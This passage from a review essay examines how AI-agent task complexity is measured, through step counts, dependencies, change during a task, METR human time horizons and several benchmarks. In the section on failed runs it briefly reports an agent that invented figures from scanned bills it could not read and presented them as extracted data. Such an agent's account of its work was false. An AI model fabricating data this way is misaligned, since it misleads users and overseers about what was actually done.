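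Chen, Zhang and colleagues looked for dependencies directly, using the available materials to sort 50 tasks from each of three benchmarks into those that are mostly one sequence, those with independent branches and those with interdependent branches. They classified 98% of the tasks from GAIA and from SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, as mostly one sequence. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose tasks use a computer's command line, 74% were mostly one sequence and 22% had interdependent branches. They marked tasks as unresolved when the materials didn't settle a task's structure, but given these percentages, that can be true of at most 4% of the tasks in any of the benchmarks.

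The materials therefore seem to be enough for a rough classification, but they may not be enough to count links. A single lookup and a chain of fifty calculations both belong in the first group, although the lookup has no links and the chain has 49.

Scoring code can reveal individual links. One *MAC-Bench* task asks agents to assign households to housing units and to produce four sets of records, covering allocation, finance, appointments and handover. Chen, Zhang and colleagues started with a correct result, removed one set of records at a time and ran the scoring code again:

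| Records removed | Parts of the task that then failed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation | Allocation, appointments, handover | 25% |
| Finance | Finance, handover | 50% |
| Appointments | Appointments, handover | 50% |

The appointments depend on the allocation, and the handover depends on the finance and appointment records. In another test, the researchers left a household's old unit in the handover records after the allocation had changed, and only the handover failed, so the handover also depends directly on the allocation. An analyst could find these four dependencies without watching an agent attempt the task.

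But scoring code contains only the dependencies its author remembered to check. The removal test showed that the handover check didn't properly confirm that the records it relied on existed, and the researchers had to correct it. An analyst counting links from the earlier version could have missed one.

Some packages record dependencies explicitly. *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (2026) has annotated links between the files in its office tasks, and 29.4% of the tasks have six or more links. A link between files isn't quite a link between acts, because an agent might use one file in several acts or combine several files in one act. In *FABLE*, by Pallagani, Aydin and colleagues (2025), the links between steps in automated plans come from formal definitions of what each action needs and changes, so an analyst can work out which actions must come first without interpreting prose. For recipes, the researchers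 had to rely on expressions such as "after stirring" and "meanwhile".

An analyst can sometimes find changes in a package too. If an environment script sends the message about the spending limit after the clerk's tenth action, the analyst can read the timing from the script, then work out which acts and links the message adds or removes. Changes that depend on the agent's own behaviour are harder to list. For example, a simulated employee may object only if the agent sends the wrong message.

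A reference solution follows one path, so it does not show whether its steps had to happen in that order. For example, it might look up the spending limit before pulling the claims. To show that this order was optional, an analyst would need a second valid solution that reverses it, or an argument that either order would work.

### The missing experiment

A direct test of the claim would give one group of annotators only the task descriptions and another group the full packages for the same tasks. Both groups would list each task's required steps, the direct links between them and any changes during the task, assuming the same reference performer and tools. The tasks should range from detailed procedures to one-line goals, and some should include scheduled changes.

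If Wang and colleagues are right, annotators with only the descriptions should agree much less about links than those with the packages, and the gap should be much smaller for steps. If both groups disagree about links to the same extent, the descriptions are probably not the main problem. The annotators may need better rules for deciding when one act must come before another.

Agreement between annotators would be a misleading measure of how well they detect change. If a description gives no hint of a change, they may all answer "none" and agree perfectly while missing every scheduled event. They may also agree on links because they imagine the same usual way of doing the job. The researchers would therefore need to check how many of the actual steps, links and changes each annotator found, and how many they invented.

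Giving some annotators a list of the steps would show how much of the trouble identifying links between steps comes from not knowing the steps. The packages should also include two different solutions where possible. With only one, annotators might copy its order, which would raise their agreement without showing that the order was necessary.

Shirai and colleagues in effect ran part of this experiment, because their annotators worked from text alone, but nobody annotated the same procedures with fuller information. Their main annotation covered 120 wikiHow articles, averaging 75 words, and took 40 hours, or 20 minutes per article. At that rate, two groups of three annotators would need about 120 hours in total for every annotator to analyse 60 tasks. The group with the full packages would need more time, because the packages are longer than those articles.

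## Counting procedural steps in agent runs

An agent's trajectory includes many activities that a short task description leaves out, because the agent has to choose and perform them. But the trajectory records them as clicks, keystrokes and commands, and it covers only one attempt, which may have been roundabout or unsuccessful. To turn trajectories into step counts, Wang and colleagues used a method that some of them had developed to compare how people and agents work.

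### From clicks to steps

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, compared 48 people with four AI agents on 16 tasks, such as matching invoices, checking attendance and designing a company's landing page. The raw records were hard to compare because people averaged 981 actions per task, even after the researchers merged consecutive keystrokes, while agents averaged 34. This was partly because an agent can write a whole file in one action.

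Their method, workflow induction, converts both kinds of record into a workflow. This is a sequence of steps, each with a goal in words and the actions that served it. The method has three stages:

1. *Segmentation.* Software compares consecutive screenshots pixel by pixel and starts a new segment where the picture changes sharply, as when someone moves from a browser to a spreadsheet.
2. *Merging.* Zooming in on a page also changes most of the pixels, so the first stage produces too many segments. A language model merges neighbours that belong together. For example, widening a column, making the header bold and adding borders become "apply formatting to data sheet".
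3. *Hierarchy.* The model arranges the steps in levels, from the whole task down to single actions. It works upwards, naming each larger step by summarising the smaller ones beneath it.

Each merge lowers the step count. Wang, Shao and colleagues describe merging segments with consistent screens, tools and goals, but their published prompt tells the model to check only whether two screens focus on the same software. By that test, a clerk who totals expense claims and then draws up a payment timetable in the same spreadsheet program produces one segment, while a clerk who copies a figure from a web page into the spreadsheet and goes back for the next produces three, because the software changes twice. The third stage can divide a long segment again, but the size of the smallest steps depends on the model's judgement and not on a fixed unit.

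A language model then checked the finished steps in two ways:

| | Actions fit the step's goal | Step is distinct |
|---|---|---|
| People's workflows | 92.8% | 83.8% |
| Agents' workflows | 95.6% | 98.1% |

The researchers compared the model's verdicts with human judgements. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.64 for the first check and 0.78 for the second.

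These results are good for a study meant to produce readable summaries of people's and agents' work, but they are weaker evidence that the number of steps is right. Under the prompt for the first check, the model had to answer yes even if the actions merely attempted to make progress or there were no actions at all. The second check tested whether a step had a single focus or lumped several topics together. If the method had needlessly split one step into three, each part could still pass, even though one step would be counted as three. Claude Sonnet 3.7 both produced the workflows and graded them.

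### The step-count formula

Wang and colleagues measure the complexity of a step by counting the finest-grained steps beneath it in the hierarchy:

complexity(v) = |G ∩ Desc(v)|

Here v is any step, which can be the whole task, G is the set of finest-grained steps, and Desc(v) is the set of steps that descend from v. Vertical bars around a set mean the number of items in it.

Suppose an agent prepares an expense report and workflow induction produces this tree:

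| Branch | Finest steps | Complexity of the branch |
|---|---|---|
| Collect the documents | Download the receipts; download the travel policy | 2 |
| Check the amounts | Convert the currencies; compare with the policy; total the claims | 3 |
| Submit the report | Email it to the manager | 1 |

The whole task has a complexity of 2 + 3 + 1 = 6. A step that isn't divided further has to count as its own descendant. Otherwise it would have a complexity of 0, whereas Wang and colleagues put single-step tasks at level 1.

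The formula treats every step in the tree as a task in its own right. One run therefore supplies a task at level 6, one at level 3, one at level 2 and at least six at level 1. This makes good use of expensive trajectories, but the low levels end up with far more data than the high ones.

The branches don't affect the total, which would still be 6 if the agent had done six unrelated errands or if each step had depended on the result of the previous one. In Wood's terms, the formula counts acts but not cues or dependencies.

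Wang and colleagues give an example for each level from 1 to 14, including these:

| Level | Example, in brief |
|---|---|
| 1 | Open the image quizzes section of an online dictionary |
| 4 | Write functions to load and prepare three datasets |
| 6 | Retrieve a program's documentation to learn how to use it |
| 8 | Try to find instructions for fine-tuning a model in its README file |
| 12 | Fill in and verify a PDF form with calculated tax credits |
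| 13 | Create and debug files for part of a web framework |
| 14 | Implement a reinforcement learning algorithm |

The general trend is plausible, but level 8 seems odd. Searching one file for instructions shouldn't take twice as many steps as writing code to prepare three datasets. The agent may have kept searching because the instructions weren't there. Debugging, at level 13, is also partly a response to the agent's own mistakes, and a better programmer would have made fewer.

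### Success rates and autonomy levels

To find out how complex a task an agent can handle, Wang and colleagues group the steps by complexity and calculate the success rate at each level:

SR(k) = (successful steps at level k) / (all steps at level k)

The agent's autonomy level is the highest level at which its success rate meets a chosen threshold, H:

Autonomy = max{k : SR(k) ≥ H}

Take an invented agent with a threshold of 80%. The last column shows the 95% confidence interval for each rate if the agent had attempted 100 independent tasks at each level:

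| Level | Success rate | Meets 80%? | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | Yes | 85–96% |
| 2 | 85% | Yes | 77–91% |
| 3 | 76% | No | 67–83% |
| 4 | 81% | Yes | 72–87% |

The formula gives an autonomy level of 4, although the agent falls short at level 3. An employer who delegated every task up to level 4 would get worse results than expected on the three-step tasks. A safer rule would set the autonomy level at the last level before the first failure, which is 2 here.

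Wang and colleagues' written definition also requires the agent to exceed the threshold "with statistical confidence", but their formula omits this requirement. If the whole confidence interval must be above 80%, only level 1 qualifies. The same results therefore give an autonomy level of 4, 2 or 1, depending on the rule. At level 4, where the rate is one percentage point above the threshold, the agent would need to attempt about 5,900 tasks before the interval was entirely above 80%.

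Without a confidence requirement, taking the highest passing level also lets luck inflate the score. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 75% at each of ten levels, and it attempts 20 tasks at each. It should have no autonomy level, because its true rate is below the 80% needed to pass. But it has a 41% chance of reaching 80% at level 10, which would give it the highest possible score, and an over 99% chance of reaching 80% on at least one level.

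Counting parts of longer runs as separate tasks also assumes that a step is as hard within a long task as it is alone. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, tested something similar with two open reasoning models. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps lowered the models' average accuracy on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. The extra material may have caused the drop. When Zhao kept the lists the same and asked for more steps, accuracy changed little for one model and rose for the other, though that comparison also removed an instruction. Either way, a success rate for two-step parts of long runs may not hold for tasks with only two steps.

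### Results by domain and skill

Wang and colleagues applied the measure to the available trajectories for their benchmarks. Outside computing, business and office work, most tasks had six steps or fewer. An autonomy level of 6 in those other domains may therefore reflect the length of the available tasks rather than the agent's limit.

Success rates fell sharply with complexity even in software engineering, the field with the most tasks and the one where agents performed best. Agents showed greater autonomy in design. Of the four broad skill categories, they did best on mental processes and work output. They struggled with finding information and coordinating with others, particularly in simpler tasks.

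The design result needs some caution because agents' methods differ most from people's in design. In Wang, Shao and colleagues' study, 90% of steps matched between agents and people in engineering, but only 72% did in design. People browsed templates and adjusted elements by eye, while agents mostly wrote code. A step count from an agent's run may therefore leave out much of what a human designer would consider the job.

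Differences between domains may also reflect differences between agents, because different benchmarks often test different agents. On the few coding benchmarks that allowed a fair comparison, the agent framework OpenHands did better than SWE-agent, and Claude models did better than GPT models, mainly on tasks of medium complexity. Wang and colleagues warn that these advantages may not hold at every level of complexity.

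They recommend using the results to decide how much work to delegate. If an agent's success rate at implementing a reinforcement learning algorithm is below the user's 80% target, the user can divide the job into simpler subtasks. This is reasonable if someone checks each part before the next begins. Without checks, an agent that succeeds at 85% of two-step tasks would complete seven in a row 32% of the time (0.85⁷), assuming independent failures. Somebody also has to make the seven parts fit together, and the step counts for the individual parts don't include that work.

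### What the 82.6% check tested

Wang and colleagues' main evidence for their levels is that the language model's judgments, based on task descriptions, matched the order of adjacent levels 82.6% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. They describe sampling ten pairs, but ten yes-or-no comparisons can't give 82.6%, so the total must have been larger, perhaps ten pairs for each benchmark or each pair of levels.

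A footnote defines "more complex" as the number of steps a person would expect when planning the task without doing it. The model was therefore comparing expected step counts with induced ones. Agreement between them suggests that the induced counts aren't just noise from the segmentation, but a model could agree perfectly without considering dependencies or change.

The check also can't test dependencies between steps, because it compares only tasks at different levels. Five separate lookups and a chain of five have the same step count, so both are at level 5 and the check never compares them.

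The two counts may not be fully independent either. In workflow induction, the name of a larger step summarizes the smaller steps in it, so a step with more parts may get a name that mentions more of them, such as "create and verify". A model could then infer the count from the wording. This can't explain every case, since the level 14 example has one of the shortest descriptions.

The check doesn't establish Wang and colleagues' conclusion that tasks at the same level have comparable complexity, because adjacent levels can differ on average while the tasks within each level vary widely. As a rough estimate, suppose expected complexity follows a bell curve within each level and the model judges it without error. A rate of 82.6% would then imply a standard deviation of about three-quarters of a level. Tasks two levels apart would be in the right order about 97% of the time, so broad bands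 of levels may be trustworthy even if single levels aren't.

Having several agents complete the same task and comparing their step counts would be a more useful check. If a task took one agent six steps and another fourteen, its level would depend on which agent did it, even if the levels were in a sensible order on average.

### Routes, detours and failed runs

Wang, Shao and colleagues provide some evidence on how much workflows differ between performers:

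| Workflows compared | Matching steps |
|---|---|
| Two people | 83.5% |
| Two agents | 70.2% |
| Agents and people who used programs, one level deeper | 34.9% |
| Agents and people who didn't use programs, one level deeper | 7.1% |

The first two rows compare the main steps of each workflow. The last two compare the smaller steps within matched main steps, where agreement is far lower. For example, a person and an agent may both "create the slides", but the person drags boxes around a screen while the agent writes a script.

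Wang and colleagues count the finest steps because they consider that level the most consistent across trajectories. The figures for smaller steps cast doubt on this but don't disprove it, because two workflows can have the same number of steps even if none of the steps match. The finest steps would be the most consistent if their size varied less than that of larger steps. To show this, Wang and colleagues would have to publish how much the counts vary between runs of the same task.

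Detours also complicate step counts. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) distinguish the length a task requires from the actual length of a run, and note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into eighty. In one of their examples, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored, then download it and start a server. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

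Workflow induction would probably handle the waiting turns well. They all look alike, so the method could merge them into one step, whereas a count of raw actions would include all 98 actions. But the method would probably count renaming the account as a step, although the task didn't require it, and would not count downloading the code or starting the server, because the agent never got that far.

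Failed runs distort the success rates as well as the counts, because the formula takes a task's level from the same run as its success or failure. Suppose 100 attempts at one six-step task turn out like this:

| What happened | Runs | Level assigned | Success rate at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gave up after three steps | 20 | 3 | 0% |
| The agent finished in six steps | 60 | 6 | 100% |
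| The agent went in circles for twelve steps and failed | 20 | 12 | 0% |

The agent completes the task 60% of the time. But if we consider only the whole task and not its parts, SR(6) is 100%, so the agent reaches autonomy level 6 at a threshold of 80%. This happens because its failed attempts are assigned to other levels, where they don't lower SR(6). If every attempt had been assigned to level 6, SR(6) would have been 60%, below the threshold.

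This might help explain why agents struggled to find information "particularly for simpler tasks". In Wang, Shao and colleagues' study, some OpenHands agents got stuck looking for the files they needed and never reached the analysis. These runs would be short, so they would lower the success rate at low complexity levels even if the full tasks were long.

A success with wasted steps has the opposite effect. An agent that takes twelve steps to complete a six-step task is credited with a success at level 12, much as the disorganised game studio would have seemed to complete a more complex project.

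It would be better to give each task one level and use it for every attempt. If different agents have completed the task in six, eight and eleven steps with the same tools, the analyst can use six, because the task can't require more than six steps, though someone may later find a shorter route. For tasks that no agent has completed, the analyst could use a recording of a person doing the work.

The shortest run must also be a real success. Wang, Shao and colleagues found an agent that couldn't read scanned bills, so it invented plausible figures and put them in a spreadsheet. They report that the steps induced from such runs often just repeat the instruction, such as extracting data from five receipts, even though the agent made up the data. Wang and colleagues use the workflow induction procedure to determine success and failure, which is convenient because smaller steps have no scoring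 code of their own. But if the procedure relies on the agent's account of what it did, a fabricated step could count as both short and successful.

### Evidence of order and change

Trajectories contain much more information about dependencies than a step count uses. Steps that matched between a person's workflow and an agent's were in the same order 99.8% of the time. Some of that order must be necessary, since nobody can present an analysis before doing it, but some may be habit. As with reference solutions, a successful run with two steps reversed would show that their order was optional.

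The content of a run gives better evidence. If an agent calculates a figure and enters it in a report ten steps later, the later step depends on the earlier one. Wang, Wen and colleagues used a language model to read 95 failed runs in full and trace such links. The original error typically occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the visible failure came a median of 67% of the run's length later. An early error can cause a late failure only if later steps rely on something it produced, such as a wrong belief or a faulty file.

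They mark each link as observed, supported by an intervention or only hypothesised, which would also be sensible when measuring coordinative complexity. But their links show how errors spread through particular runs, not which acts the task requires before others. For example, an agent may rely on an earlier result that it could easily have looked up again.

Trajectories can also show how a task changes during a run. If the message about the new spending limit arrives after the clerk's fourth step, the trajectory records when it arrived and what the clerk did differently afterwards. If the clerk had planned six steps and had to add two, the step count is eight, the same as for a task with eight steps known from the start. Counting the added steps separately would give a simple measure of dynamic complexity.

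Changes that belong to the task are hard to separate from those the agent caused. Telling them apart requires the environment's script or several runs of the same task, since a change that occurs in every run is probably part of the environment.

### Human completion time and METR's time horizon

METR measures the size of a task by how long it takes a person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents, and takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each agent attempts each task six times.

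METR fits a curve relating each agent's chance of success, p, to the human time in minutes, t:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β·log₂(t)

α and β describe the agent. Its 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. If α = 4 and β = 0.8, for instance, the 50% horizon is 2⁵ = 32 minutes and the 80% horizon is about 10 minutes. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works, and agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

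Horizons have grown so quickly that METR has struggled to find tasks long enough to measure them. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier. But the 95% confidence interval for the newer model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

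On 20 November 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker where success depended on judgement. For example, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

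Wang and colleagues' objection that completion time mixes the demands of a task with human ability has some merit. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 12-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the objection matters more for judging what an agent can do today than how fast agents are improving.

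Human times for the longest tasks are often estimated rather than measured by having someone do the work. When METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks in January, 31 of them took eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those, and the rest were estimates.

Still, METR's times depend on the ability of a fairly stable reference group of people, who have about five years' relevant experience on average and little prior knowledge of the particular project. A task's human time stays the same when a new agent attempts it, whereas Wang and colleagues' step count can change with every new agent because it comes from that agent's own trajectory.

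Time also reflects how demanding each step is, which a step count doesn't measure. Opening a folder and finding out why two sets of accounts disagree may each be one step. Suppose one task has five steps of a minute each, and another has four such steps and one that takes three hours. Both are at level 5, but the first takes 5 minutes and the second takes 184. Anyone deciding whether to trust an agent with the second task would want to know about the three-hour step.

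METR's definition of a task partly accounts for dependencies. METR treats 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could work on them at once. By the same reasoning, five separate lookups are one short task done five times and a chain of five lookups is a single longer task, although a step count would put both at level 5.

However, the time a task takes people is not a simple guide to how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. They conclude that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Difficulty also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 always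 succeeded at about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, and always failed at another third.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, reports that agents used more steps on tasks that took people longer, but that their success was less closely related to human time. Of the tasks that took people over two hours, 76% were hard for agents, but so were 44% of those that took under half an hour. The researchers attribute this to the demands of reading and using a screen. Human time and agents' steps may therefore both be reasonable measures of the amount of work, but neither captures everything that makes an agent fail.

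Timing people is also slow and expensive, and *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents for long tasks, found that few benchmarks report human times. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes predicting these times from AI models' performance. This would be much cheaper, but a task that is unusually hard for those models would get a long predicted time even if people could do it quickly.

Researchers could combine the two measures by timing each step that people take. Wang, Shao and colleagues already have recordings of people at work, divided into steps, and used them to calculate how long each task took. Times for individual steps would distinguish a task with many quick steps from one with a single long step.

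## Tests that vary steps, dependencies or change by design

A task's designer can decide in advance how many steps it has, which steps depend on others and what happens along the way, while anyone working from a task description or a trajectory has to infer these dimensions. If two versions of a task differ in only one respect, any difference in success must come from that change or from chance.

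It is hard to design tasks that differ in only one respect. In Figliè and colleagues' factory tasks, for example, cues and dependencies increased together. Tests of AI agents often have the same problem, because a new dependency or an unexpected event usually gives the agent more to do.

### Making a simple task longer

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested how many steps a language model can carry out when it is given the plan and the knowledge it needs. They supplied the knowledge as a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. The plan was one or more of these words each turn, and the model had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total.

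With one word per turn and no written reasoning, all but the two smallest of seven models were almost perfect on the first step. But by the fifteenth turn, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

If a model gets each step right with a constant probability p and never repairs a mistake, its success rate falls to s after about this many steps:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

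With s = 0.5, a model that gets 99% of steps right reaches 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right reaches 693. A small gain in step accuracy can therefore let a model finish much longer tasks. By the same formula, a limit of 15 steps implies a constant accuracy of about 95.5%, well below what Qwen3-32B achieved on its first step. The formula doesn't fit because the models became less accurate as the run went on.

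Part of the decline came from the models' own earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues replaced the earlier answers in the conversation with artificial ones, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect when all the earlier answers were right, but even they made more mistakes as the share of wrong answers rose.

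The researchers counted a step as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so errors carried down the chain don't fully explain this result. The earlier comparison between five separate lookups and a chain of five assumed that steps fail independently. But a model that gets one lookup wrong may become more likely to get the next one wrong, even if nothing in the task connects them.

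Models that reasoned before answering didn't have this problem. At turn 100, the Qwen3 "thinking" models had about the same accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong. Removing the earlier turns from the conversation also helped the models that didn't reason. Since the task was the same in each case, the effect reflects difficulty rather than complexity.

Sinha and colleagues also put all the words into a single turn and looked for the largest number of words that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, answering without written reasoning, managed no more than six. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may have much higher limits.

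By Wood's conventions, this test hardly varies component complexity. Looking up a word and adding its number is the same act each time and uses the same kinds of cue, so ten words get the same component score as two thousand. But the number of links rises when the words arrive over many turns, because each total depends on the one before. When all the words arrive at once, the model could add them in any order or in separate groups, so most of those links disappear.

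A small change to the test would separate the number of steps from the links between them. One version could give the model all twenty words at the start. The other could give it only the first word, with each dictionary entry containing a number and the next word to look up. Both versions would need twenty lookups and twenty additions, but only the second would force the model to do the lookups in order.

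Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) had earlier varied the number of different skills in *Skill-Mix*. They chose a topic and several skills at random, such as using a metaphor and a red herring, and asked a model to write a short text that showed all of them. Unlike repeating the same sum, adding skills makes the task more varied. But because the text has to stay short, each sentence also has to show more skills at once, and a lower score could come from either change.

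### Dependencies in calculations and teamwork

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) represents multiplication, logic puzzles and an optimisation problem as computation graphs. Each point is an intermediate result, and arrows show which earlier results it needs. The graph gives the number of steps, the length of the longest chain and the number of results combined at any point. The models' accuracy fell steeply as the graphs grew.

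However, a larger problem usually has both more steps and more dependencies between them. Multiplying two two-digit numbers by the school method takes four single-digit products, and multiplying two three-digit numbers takes nine. The second calculation also has more carrying and more sums to combine. The graphs show the dependencies, but if accuracy falls as the numbers get larger, we can't tell how much of the fall is due to the dependencies and how much to the extra steps.

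Dependencies should matter more when several agents share a task, because agents that split a chain of dependent steps have to wait for each other. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks. They kept the instructions, tools and total computing budget the same and tested 260 combinations of model, team and benchmark.

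Two of the benchmarks have almost the same score on their measure of "domain complexity", but teams had opposite effects on them:

| | Finance Agent | PlanCraft |
|---|---|---|
| Domain complexity (0 to 1) | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Success of a single agent | 35% | 57% |
| Team with a coordinator | 63% | 28% |
| Team of peers who debate | 61% | 33% |
| Team with a coordinator and some peer contact | 60% | 35% |
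| Separate agents whose answers are simply combined | 55% | 17% |

In Finance Agent's financial analysis tasks, one agent can look for regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third assesses the effect on operations. In PlanCraft, agents make items in the game Minecraft, and each move changes the materials available for the next. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team split the same job between one agent that researched the recipe, another that checked the inventory and a third that did the crafting. According to Kim and colleagues, only the crafting agent was necessary.

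The complexity score combines how much later steps depend on earlier ones with how hard the benchmark proved to be. Two benchmarks can therefore get similar scores for different reasons, so the scores of 0.41 and 0.42 would barely help someone decide whether to use a team. This is a good reason to report dependencies separately.

But Kim and colleagues varied the team, not the task. Finance Agent and PlanCraft differ in many ways besides their dependencies, including how well a single agent does. Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent where the single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This could explain the contrast even if dependencies had no effect.

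A high single-agent score doesn't seem to be enough on its own to produce losses as large as those on PlanCraft, where teams did 39% to 70% worse than single agents. Single agents averaged 52% on SWE-bench Verified and 63% on WorkBench, a set of common business activities. Relative to those scores, teams did 2% to 15% worse on SWE-bench Verified, and between 11% worse and 6% better on WorkBench.

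The study's regression can't show whether dependencies matter, because it has no term for how easily a task divides into independent parts. Its only measures of the task are the number of tools and the single agent's success. The evidence for dependencies comes from comparing benchmarks and reading example runs. A stronger test would give the same teams two versions of a financial question, one with parts they can answer in any order and one where each part depends on the previous answer.

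### Letting software keep track of the dependencies

Shu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Where Natural Language Ends in Agents*, kept the tasks and their dependencies fixed and varied how agents received them. They used the 20 AgentSkillOS tasks that need two to four skill packages, leaving out the ten that need only one. For each task, they wrote one plan, froze it before the evaluation and presented it in three forms:

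- *Written procedure*: the agent reads an ordinary list of steps, including which steps must come first.
- *Visible graph*: the agent also sees which earlier text each step should use, but has to keep track of this itself.
- *MetaSkill*: software starts each step only after its prerequisites have finished, and passes on the text it needs.

Two models carried out every task three times in each form. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, compared the finished work without knowing which form had produced it. It judged every pair in both orders, and the researchers recorded a tie if its two verdicts conflicted. In this table, a preference of 0.5 would mean that the judge favoured neither form:

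| Model | MetaSkill compared with | Wins | Ties | Losses | Preference for MetaSkill (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Written procedure | 23 | 22 | 15 | 0.57 (0.43–0.69) |
| GLM-5.2 | Visible graph | 22 | 22 | 16 | 0.55 (0.43–0.67) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Written procedure | 22 | 23 | 15 | 0.56 (0.47–0.65) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Visible graph | 28 | 23 | 9 | 0.66 (0.58–0.74) |

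MetaSkill did better each time, but only the last result is clearly better than an even split. If tracking dependencies were the main obstacle in these tasks, we would expect handing it to software to help more. The software also changed how agents received context and handled errors, so even the clearest result may not be due to dependency tracking alone.

The models may have rarely lost track of such short plans. Shu and colleagues checked MetaSkill's runs with GLM-5.2 and found that none of the 282 declared links was broken. They don't report the same check for the written procedure or the visible graph, so we can't tell how many mistakes the software prevented.

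Those records also give a rare count of dependencies in agent tasks. The 60 runs contained 264 steps and 282 links, and each plan ran three times, so the 20 plans have 88 steps and 94 links between them. If every plan were a single chain, there would be only 68 links, so some steps must depend directly on more than one other step. The average of 4.7 links per plan resembles a score for Wood's coordinative complexity, but it describes one chosen plan, not what every solution requires.

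The experiment doesn't show whether tasks with more links are harder, because each task kept the same number of links throughout. Comparing the 20 tasks could give some evidence, but plans with more links probably also have more steps.

### An environment that changes while the agent works

In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) built a simulated smartphone with twelve apps, such as email, calendar and shopping. Its contents can change at any time, including while the agent is deciding what to do. People wrote 800 scenarios, 160 for each of five capabilities. The two capabilities most relevant to change are *Adaptability*, where a reply or cancellation forces the agent to revise its work, and *Time*, where the agent has to act at the right moment.

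In an example from the *GAIA2* conference slides, the agent must schedule a call with Kaitlyn the next morning and one with Adelaide on Friday, then email the details. The instruction also covers what to do if either person cancels or reschedules. Adelaide then cancels, and Kaitlyn moves her call to Friday. The agent has to remove the outdated calendar entries and apply the new arrangements across several apps.

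For each scenario, the designers recorded the smallest set of state-changing actions that would complete it, any required order among those actions, and the events that occur during the scenario. This is nearly all an analyst would need to score the three dimensions. The designers let the agent search for information in any way and didn't record what it had to read, which is the main gap.

These scores are the percentages of scenarios that two models completed:

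| Type of scenario | GPT-5 (high reasoning) | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Search: mostly finding information | 79.6 | 59.8 |
| Execution: mostly taking actions | 69.2 | 57.9 |
| Adaptability | 40.4 | 38.1 |
| Time | 0.0 | 8.1 |
| Time, without the delay while the model generates its response | 34.4 | 26.7 |

GPT-5's lower score on Adaptability than on Execution may not be entirely due to change, because the two sets contain different scenarios. Froger and colleagues say that the capabilities overlap and aren't strictly separate. An Adaptability scenario also has at least two parts, the original request and the response to what happens next, and the agent has to get both right. If GPT-5 completed 69% of the original requests, the same rate as on Execution, it would need to get only 58% of the responses right to score 40% overall. Success rates for each part would show how much of the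 drop comes from the response to change.

The agent is also told in advance to update the calendar if Kaitlyn reschedules, though not that she will move her call to Friday. An analyst could treat the rescheduling as a branch in a known procedure, which is closer to coordinative complexity than to an unforeseen change. The designers included this instruction because they needed each scenario to have one clearly correct response.

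The two rows for Time are a much better comparison, because they use the same scenarios. In the ordinary version, the clock keeps running while the model generates its response. Removing that delay raised GPT-5's score from 0% to 34%. With less reasoning, GPT-5 did better on the ordinary Time scenarios and worse on Execution:

| GPT-5's level of reasoning | Execution | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 5.2% |
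| Low | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 0.0% |

A slow agent can therefore fail a timed scenario even if it chooses the right actions. The deadline is part of the task, but how hard it is to meet depends on the agent's speed. Speeding up the model would raise its score without making it better at revising plans.

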